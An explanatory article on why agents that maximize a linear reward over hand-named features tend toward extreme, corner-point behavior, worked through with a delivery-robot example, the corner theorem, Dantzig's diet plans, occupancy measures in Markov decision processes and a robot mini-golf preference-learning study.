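# Why linear rewards over hand-named features lead to extreme behavior

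## Rewards written as weighted sums of named features

A reward function is a rule that scores what an agent does, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, training adjusts an agent's behavior to raise its total score. People therefore use the reward function to specify what they want. For chess, it can simply give one point for a win and none for a loss. A reward function for driving a car or carrying coffee across a kitchen is harder to write, because people care about several things at once and have to combine them into a single number.

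Designers often write a reward as a weighted sum. They name a few measurable features, such as speed, distance and smoothness, multiply each by a fixed weight, and add the results. Researchers call this a linear reward. It is easy to write and read, but an agent that maximizes it tends to push some of the named features as far as they will go, and may sacrifice anything the designer didn't name.

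### Scoring a state and a course of behavior

A feature is a measurable property, named by a person, of a state or of a whole course of behavior. A state is a snapshot of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used four features that matter to the task: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person, and how upright the cup is. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the list of weights. The linear reward is then

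R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the products. In an invented version with two features, uprightness is measured from 0 to 1 and has weight 5, while distance from the laptop is measured in meters and has weight 2. A state with uprightness 0.9 and distance 0.5 scores 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.5.

A course of behavior, or trajectory, is a sequence of states, and its reward is the sum of their rewards. Because the weights stay the same from step to step, one can total the features first and apply the weights once:

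R(ξ) = w·φ(s₀) + w·φ(s₁) + … = w·φ(ξ),

where ξ is the trajectory and φ(ξ) holds the feature totals. If the next two states have uprightness 0.8 and 1.0 and distances 0.6 and 0.4, the totals over three steps are 2.7 and 1.5, and the trajectory scores 16.5. Only the totals count. A cup that tilts a little for ten steps (0.9 each time) gets the same uprightness score as a cup that stands perfectly straight for nine steps and lies on its side for one. Designers can avoid some of this by measuring a feature over the whole trajectory from the start. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, give the example of the minimum distance to an obstacle.

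The same arithmetic extends to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in every state. One policy can produce many different trajectories by chance, so Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the feature totals over these trajectories, counting later steps less. They called these averages the feature expectations of the policy π, written μ(π). The value of the policy is w·μ(π), so with k features it depends on the policy's behavior only through k numbers, however complicated that behavior is.

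### What the agent can reach and what people want

The feasible set contains all combinations of feature values that the agent can bring about. Physics, time and energy limit it, so a delivery van cannot be both very fast and very economical on the same trip. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that an agent can flip a weighted coin at the start and follow one policy on heads and another on tails. Its feature expectations are then an average of the two policies' expectations, weighted by the coin's probabilities. So if two points are feasible on average, every point on the straight line between them is too. A corner is a feasible point that is not a mixture of two others, and maximizing a linear reward leads to corners.

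The proxy is the objective that designers give the agent. The true value is what people want, written as a function of all the features that matter to them. The two can differ even when the designers are competent and careful. Abbeel and Ng remarked that the "true" reward for driving is perhaps the driver's personal happiness, which is very hard to express as a function of the positions of cars. An omitted feature is one that matters to people but has no weight in the proxy.

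Optimization pressure is how hard the agent searches for outcomes that score well on the proxy. An agent that compares five routes and takes the best applies little of it. The driving system in *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies more, because it recomputes the trajectory with the highest weighted sum at every time step. Mathematical treatments often assume the limiting case, an agent that always finds the maximum.

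### Why designers choose a weighted sum

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) sets out the case for linear rewards. Part of that case comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early work on inferring a reward from observed behavior. According to Shi and Knox's summary, Ng and Russell held that the computation is feasible only if the reward is linear, that a linear reward is "generally sufficient", that it covers a representative sample of the states, and that designers can relax constraints by adding penalties.

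Ng and Russell wanted a reward under which the observed behavior is the best available. Nobody can list a separate reward for each state if there are infinitely many. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, only the weights are unknown, and each requirement that the observed behavior score at least as well as some alternative becomes a linear inequality in those weights. Linear programming, a standard technique, solves such systems efficiently. If no weights satisfy every inequality, the program can allow violations and penalize them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that most of the recent methods at that time expressed the reward as a weighted sum.

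Shi and Knox add that people can interpret the resulting reward, and that linearity makes other techniques possible. With successor features, for example, an agent learns how much of each feature a policy will accumulate, so it can re-score that policy under new weights without relearning everything. Shi and Knox's own procedure for fitting weights also depends on the geometry of linear inequalities.

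According to Shi and Knox, Ng and Russell consider linear rewards "generally sufficient" because the features themselves can carry any nonlinearity. Dennler and colleagues likewise defend the linear form on the grounds that features can be arbitrarily complex. The linear form by itself therefore rules out very little, but a reward over raw speed and raw distance still lacks the nonlinearity that other features could have supplied. Abbeel and Ng offer a more exact reassurance. If the true reward equals a weighted sum plus an error, their algorithm's performance falls short of the expert's by an amount proportional to the largest error at any state. A weighted sum that fits well in common states but badly in a few rare ones therefore gets only a weak guarantee.

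### Learning the weights from comparisons

Naming features is often easier than weighting them. Abbeel and Ng listed what they cared about when driving on a highway, including following distance, pedestrians, a reasonable speed and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They knew how to drive, but said they could not confidently turn the list into a reward for driving well.

Preference learning estimates the weights from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. It suits people who find it hard to demonstrate the motion they want or to score it numerically, a difficulty Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues noted in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (2017). The system shows two trajectories, A and B, and the person picks one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) is the difference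 in reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half; if A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 0.88. The algorithm looks for weights that make the recorded choices likely. If choices are noiseless, picking A means that w·φ(A) is at least w·φ(B), which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) notes that one answer carries at most one bit of information, so many systems choose which questions to ask. Sadigh and colleagues chose each question to eliminate as much of the space of candidate rewards as possible.

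A reward with few weights can be learned from few answers. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), the reward for a simulated car had four features: keeping to its lane, high speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions. Seventy queries were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly, though the set-up fixed its speed and optimized only the steering. The learned weights were also readable. Two users' weights differed slightly on collision avoidance, which the researchers linked to a more aggressive driving style. By contrast, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues write in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that methods with less structured rewards need tremendous amounts of data.

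*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares learned linear rewards with neural networks trained on preferences over real trajectories. The tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, choosing insulin doses and driving in highway traffic. The linear method needed substantially fewer labels than a network that scores individual steps, and tended to match or beat a network that ranks whole trajectories. But the methods differed in more than linearity, since the linear one also selected its questions and used features that language models had designed for the task.

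Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success by whether the learned reward put 500 sample trajectories in the same order as the target reward. They did not train agents on the learned rewards, because training required too many resources. Their ranking measure is limited because a reward can order most trajectories correctly and still be wrong about the few at the top, which are the ones a maximizing agent would pursue.

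### From objectives to features: the August 2026 framework

Preference learning starts with features already chosen, and Shi and Knox propose a framework for choosing them. A designer lists a task's objectives and asks why each one matters until only basic objectives remain. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to minimize time, and driving smoothly is a way to minimize passenger discomfort. Basic objectives often can't be measured directly, so the designer substitutes outcome variables, such as trip duration in seconds for time and peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) for collisions.

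A gap between proxy and true value can open when designers choose measurable variables to represent an objective. Shi and Knox assume that some set of measurable variables captures each objective, and they suggest redefining any objective for which this isn't true. If an agent could game one measure, they advise adding others until gaming all of them at once would require roughly the behavior that people wanted.

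To shorten the list, the designer next draws a graph of which variables cause which and assigns each variable a penalty. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total penalty that covers every variable of interest. A variable counts as covered if it is in the selection or if all its direct causes are covered. This rule accounts for which variables cause which, but not for the mathematical form of the relationship. For example, distance and speed together determine trip duration, so selecting them covers it, but duration is distance divided by speed, which no weighted sum of the two can equal.

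The last step fits the weights by asking for preferences between invented pairs of outcomes. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preference, so only their relative sizes matter. The algorithm keeps the region of weights consistent with every answer so far and picks a question that cuts through the middle of that region. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ rises with the required precision. The default version uses only positive weights because it assumes the designer has oriented each variable so that more is better.

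Shi and Knox report no experiments. They prove that the minimum-cost covering selection of variables can be found by solving a standard network-flow problem, and they take the bound on the number of questions from earlier work on convex optimization. They consider it an advantage that answers in the weight-fitting step can never conflict. But because each question cuts through the middle of the region of possible weights, some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. The procedure will therefore return weights even for a person whose preferences are not a weighted sum at all, with no contradiction to alert the designer.

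### The form in current use

Linear rewards remain common in 2026, especially in robotics. Merker and colleagues, writing in October, used one for robot arms that carry cups, utensils and knives near people. Dennler and colleagues used one to let people teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small social robot how to gesture. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) apply linear rewards to ethics by representing each agent's value system as a set of weights on separate human values. They tested this approach in a simulated firefighting task and in route choice on a road network modeled on Shanghai's.

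Language models now do some of the naming that people used to do. In work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, one model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and together they draft the features. For a pandemic, these might be the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of restrictions and hospital capacity. The results are good but vary by objective. For one insulin objective, a language model labeled preferences from a written description, and the resulting linear reward reached a rank correlation of 0.85 with the target, where 1 means identical order. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description reached 0.27. For one traffic objective, writing the reward directly worked better.

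Other researchers have moved away from fixed lists of features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, added a feature learned by a neural network to the hand-coded ones in a driving task, and the reward predicted people's choices better. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They argue that a robot brought into a factory to assemble chairs may have no feature for the angle of a chair leg, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

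### A delivery robot with ten units of effort

A small invented example makes it possible to work out the consequences by hand. A delivery robot has 10 units of effort to divide among speed x, tidiness y and quiet z. It may leave some effort unused, and it cannot spend a negative amount. Its feasible set is therefore

x + y + z ≤ 10, with x, y, z ≥ 0.

The designer's reward, the proxy, is R = 3x + 2y. In the notation above, the features are (x, y, z) and the weights are (3, 2, 0), so quiet is an omitted feature. The true value is

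V = √x + √y + √z.

People in this example care about all three features equally, and each extra unit of a feature is worth less to them than the one before. The first unit of speed adds 1 to the true value, and the tenth adds about 0.16. Every unit of speed adds 3 to the proxy reward.

The proxy thus differs from the true value in two ways. It is linear where people's preferences level off, and it leaves out quiet. Two ways of spending 9 units can have the same true value but different proxy scores. Spending 4 units on speed, 4 on tidiness and 1 on quiet gives a proxy score of 20 and a true value of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the amounts for tidiness and quiet lowers the proxy score to 14 but leaves the true value at 5.

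## Why a linear reward is maximized at a corner

The delivery robot, whose proxy reward is 3x + 2y for speed x and tidiness y, scores highest when it puts all 10 units of effort into speed. Most other weights would give an equally one-sided result. On any bounded set with flat sides, a linear function has a maximum at a corner, and at each corner of this robot's feasible set, the robot either puts all its effort into one feature or makes no effort at all.

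### The theorem and its proof

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube. It consists of all the points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. The robot's feasible set is a polytope defined by four inequalities: the effort budget x + y + z ≤ 10 and a lower limit of zero on each feature. It is a pyramid with a triangular base, with corners at (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). An inequality is tight at a point if its two sides are equal there, and otherwise it has slack. At (10, 0, 0), for example, the effort budget and the lower limits on tidiness and quiet are tight.

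The theorem is that at least one corner of a polytope has a reward as high as any other feasible point. Robinson (2013), in *Introduction to Mathematical Optimization*, gives an algebraic proof. In words, it amounts to a walk through the feasible set:

1. Start at any feasible point that is not a corner. By definition it is a mixture of two other feasible points, so it lies on the line between them. One can move a little way along that line in either direction and stay in the set.
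2. Along a straight line, a linear reward changes at a constant rate. If it falls in one direction, it rises in the other. Move in a direction in which it doesn't fall.
3. Every inequality that was tight at the start stays tight along the way. If moving one way gave it slack, moving the other way would break it, and both ways are open.
4. Because the set is bounded, the walk reaches a side, where an inequality that had slack becomes tight. The reward is now at least as high as at the start, and at least one more inequality is tight.
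5. If the new point is not a corner, repeat. The list of inequalities is finite, so the walk must end, and it can only end at a corner.

So for every feasible point, some corner is at least as good. Since a polytope has a finite number of corners, the best of them maximizes the reward over the whole set.

Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. If the reward is linear, the reward at any point is the same weighted average of the rewards at the corners, so it can't be higher than the highest reward at a corner.

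The set has to be bounded. If the robot had unlimited effort, its reward would have no maximum, since more speed would always score higher.

### The delivery robot's choice

Comparing four corners is enough to solve the robot's problem. Doing nothing scores 0, all speed scores 30, all tidiness scores 20 and all quiet scores 0. So the robot picks all speed, (10, 0, 0), which has a true value of √10, or about 3.16. An even split of 3⅓ units each has a true value of about 5.48, the highest possible, but its proxy score is only 16.7.

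Moving one unit of effort from tidiness to speed adds 3 points to the proxy and takes away 2, for a gain of 1. The gain is the same whether the robot already has one unit of speed or nine, so if the first transfer is worth making, all the later ones are too. The true value, by contrast, rises less with each transfer, and falls with further transfers once speed has the larger share.

Adding quiet to the reward wouldn't necessarily change the outcome. With 3x + 2y + 2.5z, the robot still puts everything into speed, because speed still has the largest weight. With equal weights, as in x + y + z, every way of spending 10 units earns 10 points, so the even split only ties with the rest. No weights make the even split the single best choice. Its reward is the average of the rewards for all speed, all tidiness and all quiet, so at least one of those corners must do as well or better.

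### Jumps when the weights change

Now lower the weight on speed and leave the weight on tidiness at 2.

| Weight on speed | Best use of 10 units | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all speed | 30 | 3.16 |
| 2.1 | all speed | 21 | 3.16 |
| 2 | any split between speed and tidiness | 20 | 3.16 to 4.47 |
| 1.9 | all tidiness | 20 | 3.16 |

As the weight on speed falls from 3 to 2.1, the robot's behavior doesn't change. Between 2.1 and 1.9, all of its effort moves from speed to tidiness. A designer who finds the robot too hasty and gradually lowers the weight on speed will see no effect for a long time, and then the robot will stop putting any effort into speed.

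At a weight of exactly 2, every point on the edge between the two corners is optimal. The theorem guarantees that some corner is among the best points, but other points can tie with it. Here the proxy gives the same score whether the robot divides its effort evenly, for a true value of 4.47, or goes to an extreme, for 3.16, so the outcome depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for such problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges and so returns a corner.

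Any small error in a weight removes a tie of this kind. Designers who estimate weights from people's choices will almost never get two exactly equal weights, and they may have trouble telling which is larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose weight on speed is 2.1 prefers an extra unit of speed to an extra unit of tidiness 52.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a person whose weight is 1.9. The two people answer such questions almost alike, but robots that maximize these two people's rewards do opposite things.

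Robinson calculates how much a profit can change before the best plan changes, using a company that makes two products with limited paint, fasteners and labor. At profits of $40 and $10 per item, the best plan is to make 28 of the first product and 60 of the second. With the second product's profit fixed at $10, that plan stays the best while the first product's profit is between $15 and $50. Just above $50, the best plan becomes 40 of the first product and none of the second. Just below $15, it becomes 20 and 72, a much smaller change. The size of the jump depends on how far apart the neighboring corners are.

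### Corners that mix several features

The company's best plan is a corner, yet it includes plenty of both products. The number of limits affects how lopsided a corner is. When quantities can't be negative, at least one corner with the highest reward has no more nonzero quantities than there are other limits. The delivery robot's only other limit is its effort budget, so it ends up with one nonzero feature. The company's plan uses up two limited supplies, paint and fasteners, so it can include both products.

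A designer can make the robot less one-sided by adding limits. If speed may not exceed 6, the best choice becomes (6, 4, 0). The proxy score falls from 30 to 26, and the true value rises from 3.16 to 4.45. But the robot has only moved to another corner, where speed is at its cap and quiet is still zero. The designer's cap determines the amount of speed, since the robot still has no reason under these weights to stop below it.

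### Dantzig's diet

Finding the cheapest adequate diet was an early test of linear programming. In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate based on 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. With nine requirements, some cheapest diet needs at most nine of the foods. Stigler had no method for finding the exact minimum, so he worked by trial and elimination. Dietitians' low-cost diets at the time cost two or three times as much as his because they took account of taste, variety and the prestige of foods. Stigler knew his objective left these out, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

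In 1947 George Dantzig developed the simplex method, and a team at the US National Bureau of Standards tried it on Stigler's data. Nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 working days between them. They found a minimum cost of $39.69 a year, only 24 cents below Stigler's estimate.

A few years later, when Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation in California, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals. He told the story in *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990), which Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes at length. Dantzig limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day. Because diets make people hungry, he chose to maximize the feeling of being full. He scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water, and entered data on more than 500 foods.

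The first plan looked odd but conceivable, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all its weight counted toward fullness. After Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried dissolving four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig then capped bouillon at three cubes a day.

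The next plan included two pounds of bran a day. He capped the bran, and the plan after that was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. His wife, Anne, then took over. She borrowed some good ideas from the computer's menus and put him on her own diet, and he lost 22 pounds.

Each of these plans was a correct solution to the problem as Dantzig had entered it. The vinegar came from an error in the data, and the bouillon from the lack of any limit on salt. Linearity made both mistakes much worse. In the model, the two-hundredth cube added as much fullness as the first, so nothing in the objective favored stopping at a sensible number. Capping one food can also shift the excess to another. When Dantzig capped bran, the program moved to a nearby corner with a similarly absurd amount of molasses. According to Dantzig, upper bounds on variables in linear programming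 began with his limit on bouillon cubes.

### Curved feasible sets

A robot's feasible set can also have curved sides. Suppose another robot has only two features, speed (x) and tidiness (y), and can reach any point where x² + y² ≤ 100 and neither feature is negative. With the same weights of 3 and 2, the best point is about (8.3, 5.5). It is on the boundary, as the maximum of a linear reward always is unless all the weights are zero, but the robot is both fast and fairly tidy.

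In this set, gaining the last bit of speed means giving up a lot of tidiness. If the robot at (10, 0) slows to 9.9, its tidiness rises from 0 to about 1.4. It loses 0.3 points for speed and gains 2.8 for tidiness. Further slowing brings smaller gains in tidiness, and at (8.3, 5.5) the gains and losses balance. A linear reward can still lead to a mixture here because the returns diminish in what the robot can achieve.

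The best point also moves gradually as the weights change. When the weight on speed falls from 3 to 1.9, the best point goes from (8.3, 5.5) to about (6.9, 7.2). On the flat-sided set, the same change moved all the effort from one feature to the other.

In the technical sense, (8.3, 5.5) is still a corner, because it isn't a mixture of other feasible points. Robinson notes that the same is true of every point on the edge of a disk. The theorem therefore also holds for bounded sets that bulge outward, provided they include their boundary, but a corner of such a set isn't necessarily a lopsided choice. Predicting how extreme an agent will be requires knowing both its reward and the shape of its feasible set.

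Designers can also build the curve into the features. In some driving rewards, for example, a feature measures how far the car's speed is from a preferred speed.

### Frontiers that bend inward

The frontier of achievable trade-offs, or Pareto front, contains the options for which no feature can improve unless another gets worse. This frontier can also bend inward. For example, a robot might have three fixed modes that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and tidiness. The balanced mode is on the frontier because neither of the others beats it on both features. If the true value is √speed + √tidiness, the balanced mode is also the best of the three, with a value of 4 compared with 3.16 for each of the others.

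No weighted sum with positive weights will select the balanced mode. With weights w₁ and w₂, the two extreme modes score 10w₁ and 10w₂, which average 5(w₁ + w₂). The balanced mode scores 4(w₁ + w₂), so at least one of the extremes beats it. All points with the same linear reward lie on a straight line, and maximizing the reward means sliding that line outward until it is about to leave the set. As *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) points out, these lines cannot be tangent to the parts of the frontier that bend inward.

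Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, observed this in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test for reinforcement learning with several objectives. The agent steers a submarine to treasures that are worth more the farther away they are, but it loses a point for each step. In the version they used, the frontier bends inward and has ten trade-offs, one for each treasure. They trained agents with 11 weightings of treasure against time, from all weight on one to all weight on the other. The agents found only two of the ten trade-offs, those for the nearest and most distant treasures.

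The loss barely showed in a common summary score, which measures the area of outcomes that the discovered trade-offs match or beat. The two extremes scored 778 out of a possible 802. Shah and Jeewa also tried Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of many trade-offs at once instead of adding them up. It found nine of the ten trade-offs.

Another alternative is the Chebyshev rule, which scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For the robot with three modes, if the ideal is (10, 10) and the features are weighted equally, the largest shortfall is 10 in each extreme mode and 6 in the balanced one, so the rule picks the balanced mode. In Deep Sea Treasure, however, the rule found only three trade-offs, even though the frontier's shape did not prevent it from finding more. Some of the failures in this experiment therefore came from the learning algorithm. In a second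 task, with three objectives and a frontier of unknown shape, linear rewards found more trade-offs than the Chebyshev rule.

The limitation also matters less when the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a method for improving the software around an AI agent on two objectives at once. In early rounds on one benchmark, only two versions were on the frontier. By the last round, a single version was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have selected it.

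An agent that is allowed to act at random can fill in an inward bend in the trade-offs, at least on average. In Deep Sea Treasure, one of the trade-offs that the linear rewards missed has a treasure value of about 2.0 and a time penalty of 4.1, with later steps counting for less. An agent that goes for the most distant treasure with probability 0.405, and for the nearest one otherwise, has the same average time penalty but an average treasure value of 8.1.

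On any single trip, though, the agent still goes to one extreme or the other. Similarly, a delivery robot might alternate between days spent entirely on speed and days spent entirely on tidiness. It averages 5 units of each, and the true value of that average is 4.47, but if people judge each day separately, every day is worth 3.16.

### Agents that act over time

The delivery robot makes one choice, but most agents make a sequence of choices, which is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines this model by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. A policy can depend on the agent's whole history and can choose actions at random. Below, "deterministic" refers to the simplest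 policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million.

To apply the corner theorem, one needs a flat-sided set that represents everything the agent could do. The occupancy measure provides it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to study what happens when an agent optimizes a proxy too hard. They define the occupancy measure of a policy π as

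η(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

For a given policy, η(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting less. The expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is a linear function of η with the rewards R(s, a) as its weights.

The delivery robot fits this model if it has one state, a discount factor of 0.9, and four actions: hurry, tidy, keep quiet and idle. Each of the first three adds one unit of its feature. The discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The occupancies of the first three actions can therefore be any nonnegative numbers x, y and z that total at most 10, which is the robot's original feasible set. The corner (10, 0, 0) corresponds to hurrying at every step, and the even split corresponds to choosing at random among the three useful actions.

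With more states, an occupancy measure also has to be consistent with how the agent moves around. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, so for every state s′,

(total occupancy of s′) = (probability of starting in s′) + γ × (sum of η(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a) over all s and a).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. There is one such linear equation per state, and no occupancy can be negative, so the set of possible occupancies has flat sides. The set is also bounded, because the occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ).

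Every solution of the equations corresponds to a real policy. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, construct the policy by taking each action in proportion to its share of the state's occupancy. If a state has an occupancy of 4, of which 3 belongs to turning left, the agent turns left there three times out of four. In states it never visits, it can take any action. The achievable occupancy measures therefore form a polytope.

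Every corner of this polytope corresponds to a deterministic policy. Karwowski and colleagues prove this by taking an occupancy measure that involves more than one action in some state and splitting it in two. They choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions already in use, and subtract as large a multiple of its occupancy measure as possible without making any entry negative. At least one entry falls to zero, so the remainder, scaled back up, is a valid occupancy measure that uses fewer actions. The original is therefore a mixture of two other occupancy measures, which means it isn't a corner. Since the total reward is linear and has a maximum at some corner, some optimal policy is deterministic.

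This result holds for any reward that adds up step by step, even if it isn't linear in the features, such as one that scores speed at each step by its square root. An agent with that reward could have a deterministic optimal policy of always driving at medium speed, so a deterministic policy isn't necessarily extreme.

A policy's feature totals are weighted sums of its occupancies, so the set of achievable totals is a linear projection of the occupancy polytope. For long-run averages, Luo and Pappas prove that this set is also a polytope and that each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy, although some deterministic policies have totals in its interior. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves the corresponding result for discounted totals. An agent with a reward that is linear in the features can therefore always reach its maximum at a corner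 of the set of feature totals.

How extreme that corner is depends on the shape of the set. Luo and Pappas show that the agent's behavior at neighboring corners of the occupancy polytope differs in just one state. The delivery robot has only one state, so moving to the next corner changes everything it does. With thousands of states, the same move may change very little, and the set of feature totals can have so many small sides that it looks almost round.

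One of their examples is a sensor that has limited energy and reports to a distant receiver over an unreliable channel. Every corner of its frontier is a threshold policy, under which the sensor stays silent until some quantity passes a set level and then transmits. The sensor can transmit at a moderate rate even though it maximizes a linear reward, because a report is worth more at some moments than at others. The delivery robot always hurries because it gains the same amount from hurrying at every step.

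When an objective isn't linear in the totals, the best policy can be a mixture. Luo and Pappas prove that if an objective improves whenever any of K totals improves, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal. The delivery robot's true value has three features, and its best policy mixes three corners equally. Nonlinear objectives are harder to optimize because standard methods build up a policy's value one step at a time, which works only if the objective is a sum over steps. Random policies can also be hard to justify in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of health care, where a policy would choose a patient's treatment partly by chance.

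An agent can also mix without randomness if its policy can depend on the time. A delivery robot that alternates between hurrying and tidying at each step gets about 5.3 units of speed and 4.7 of tidiness, for a true value of 4.47. Its linear reward is 25.3, compared with 30 for hurrying all the time, so training that maximizes this reward will discourage alternating.

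## Preferences for a moderate amount: the mini-golf robot

In the delivery example, people want as much speed, tidiness and quiet as they can get, and only the robot's limited effort forces a compromise. With many other quantities, people want a moderate amount even when more would take no extra effort. A handshake can be too limp or too firm, and a golf ball can stop short of the hole or roll past it. A linear reward over the raw quantity can't represent such a preference.

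### One weight, one direction

Suppose a reward for hitting a golf ball contains the term wx, where x is the speed of the shot. Other things being equal, a faster shot always scores higher if w is positive, a slower shot always scores higher if w is negative, and speed makes no difference if w is zero. No value of w makes a medium speed score higher than both a slower and a faster one, because the reward for the medium speed is a weighted average of the rewards for the other two.

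The limit also affects algorithms that learn w from comparisons. Suppose a person prefers a speed of 2 to a speed of 1, and also prefers 2 to 3. Preferring 2 to 1 points to a positive weight, and preferring 2 to 3 points to a negative one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of getting both answers is

1 / (1 + e^(−w)) × 1 / (1 + e^w),

which is highest at w = 0, where it equals one quarter. The best-fitting linear reward thus describes someone who doesn't care about speed and answers at random, even though this person's answers are perfectly consistent. If the fast option is 5 instead of 3, the best fit is a weight of about −0.45, and a robot that maximizes the learned reward will hit the ball as slowly as it can.

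A linear reward can still produce a moderate speed on a curved feasible set, but that speed depends on what the robot gives up by going faster and may be unrelated to the speed people like. If the robot can set each feature independently, it faces no trade-off, and a linear reward pushes every feature with a nonzero weight to one end of its range.

### Ten people teach a robot to play

Biyik and colleagues tested this limit with people in 2020. They used a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, to hit a ball toward eight targets. They fixed some of the arm's joints so that the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the only two features of the reward. Each user gave each target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, so it had to learn which combinations of speed and angle the user liked.

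Ten people aged 19 to 28 each answered 50 questions. For each question, the robot demonstrated two shots and the user picked the better one. Three learning methods each used 15 of the answers. The researchers generated the other five questions at random to test how well each learned reward predicted the user's choices. They shuffled all 50 questions, so users did not work through one method at a time.

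The robot then made three more shots, each maximizing the reward that one of the methods had learned. The user rated each shot from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), again in shuffled order.

### The Gaussian process reward

The linear method had to learn two weights, one for speed and one for angle. The other two methods used a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which every possible shot has its own unknown reward and similar shots tend to have similar rewards. In a basic version, the correlation between the rewards of two shots is e^(−θd²), where d is the distance between their feature values and θ controls how quickly the correlation falls as d grows. With θ = 1, the correlation is 0.99 for shots 0.1 apart and 0.02 for shots 2 apart.

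If a user prefers shot A to shot B, the Gaussian process raises its reward estimate for A and similar shots, lowers it for B and similar shots, and changes little elsewhere. In a linear model, the same answer shifts the weights, which changes the estimated reward of nearly every shot. A Gaussian process reward can have a peak anywhere, or several peaks. The Gaussian process also estimates its uncertainty about each shot, which is large in regions the user's answers have not covered.

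One Gaussian process method chose its questions at random. The other, like the linear method, chose the question with the highest expected information gain. This favors questions that the user can answer with confidence but whose answers the model can't predict. Comparing a shot with itself, for instance, provides no information, because the user can only guess.

### Accuracy and ratings

| Method | Choice of questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of final shot |
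|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | most informative | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | random | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | most informative | 0.74 | 6.9 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than both other methods on both measures. But the test had only 50 questions, five for each of ten users, so the accuracies of 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions. Guessing would give about 25.

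The ratings of the final shots differ much more. The linear method's average of 3.4 is well below the middle of the scale. According to Biyik and colleagues, the method occasionally earned a high rating when the user's favorite target was near the edge, but it generally failed to produce the shot the user wanted.

The linear method predicted choices as well as the Gaussian process with random questions, but its final shots got lower ratings, 3.4 compared with 5.1. The researchers report no significance test for that difference. A plausible explanation is that a linear reward can predict many choices correctly by capturing a general tendency, such as a user's preference for targets on the left. The final shot, however, depends only on where the learned reward is highest, and a linear reward is highest at an extreme.

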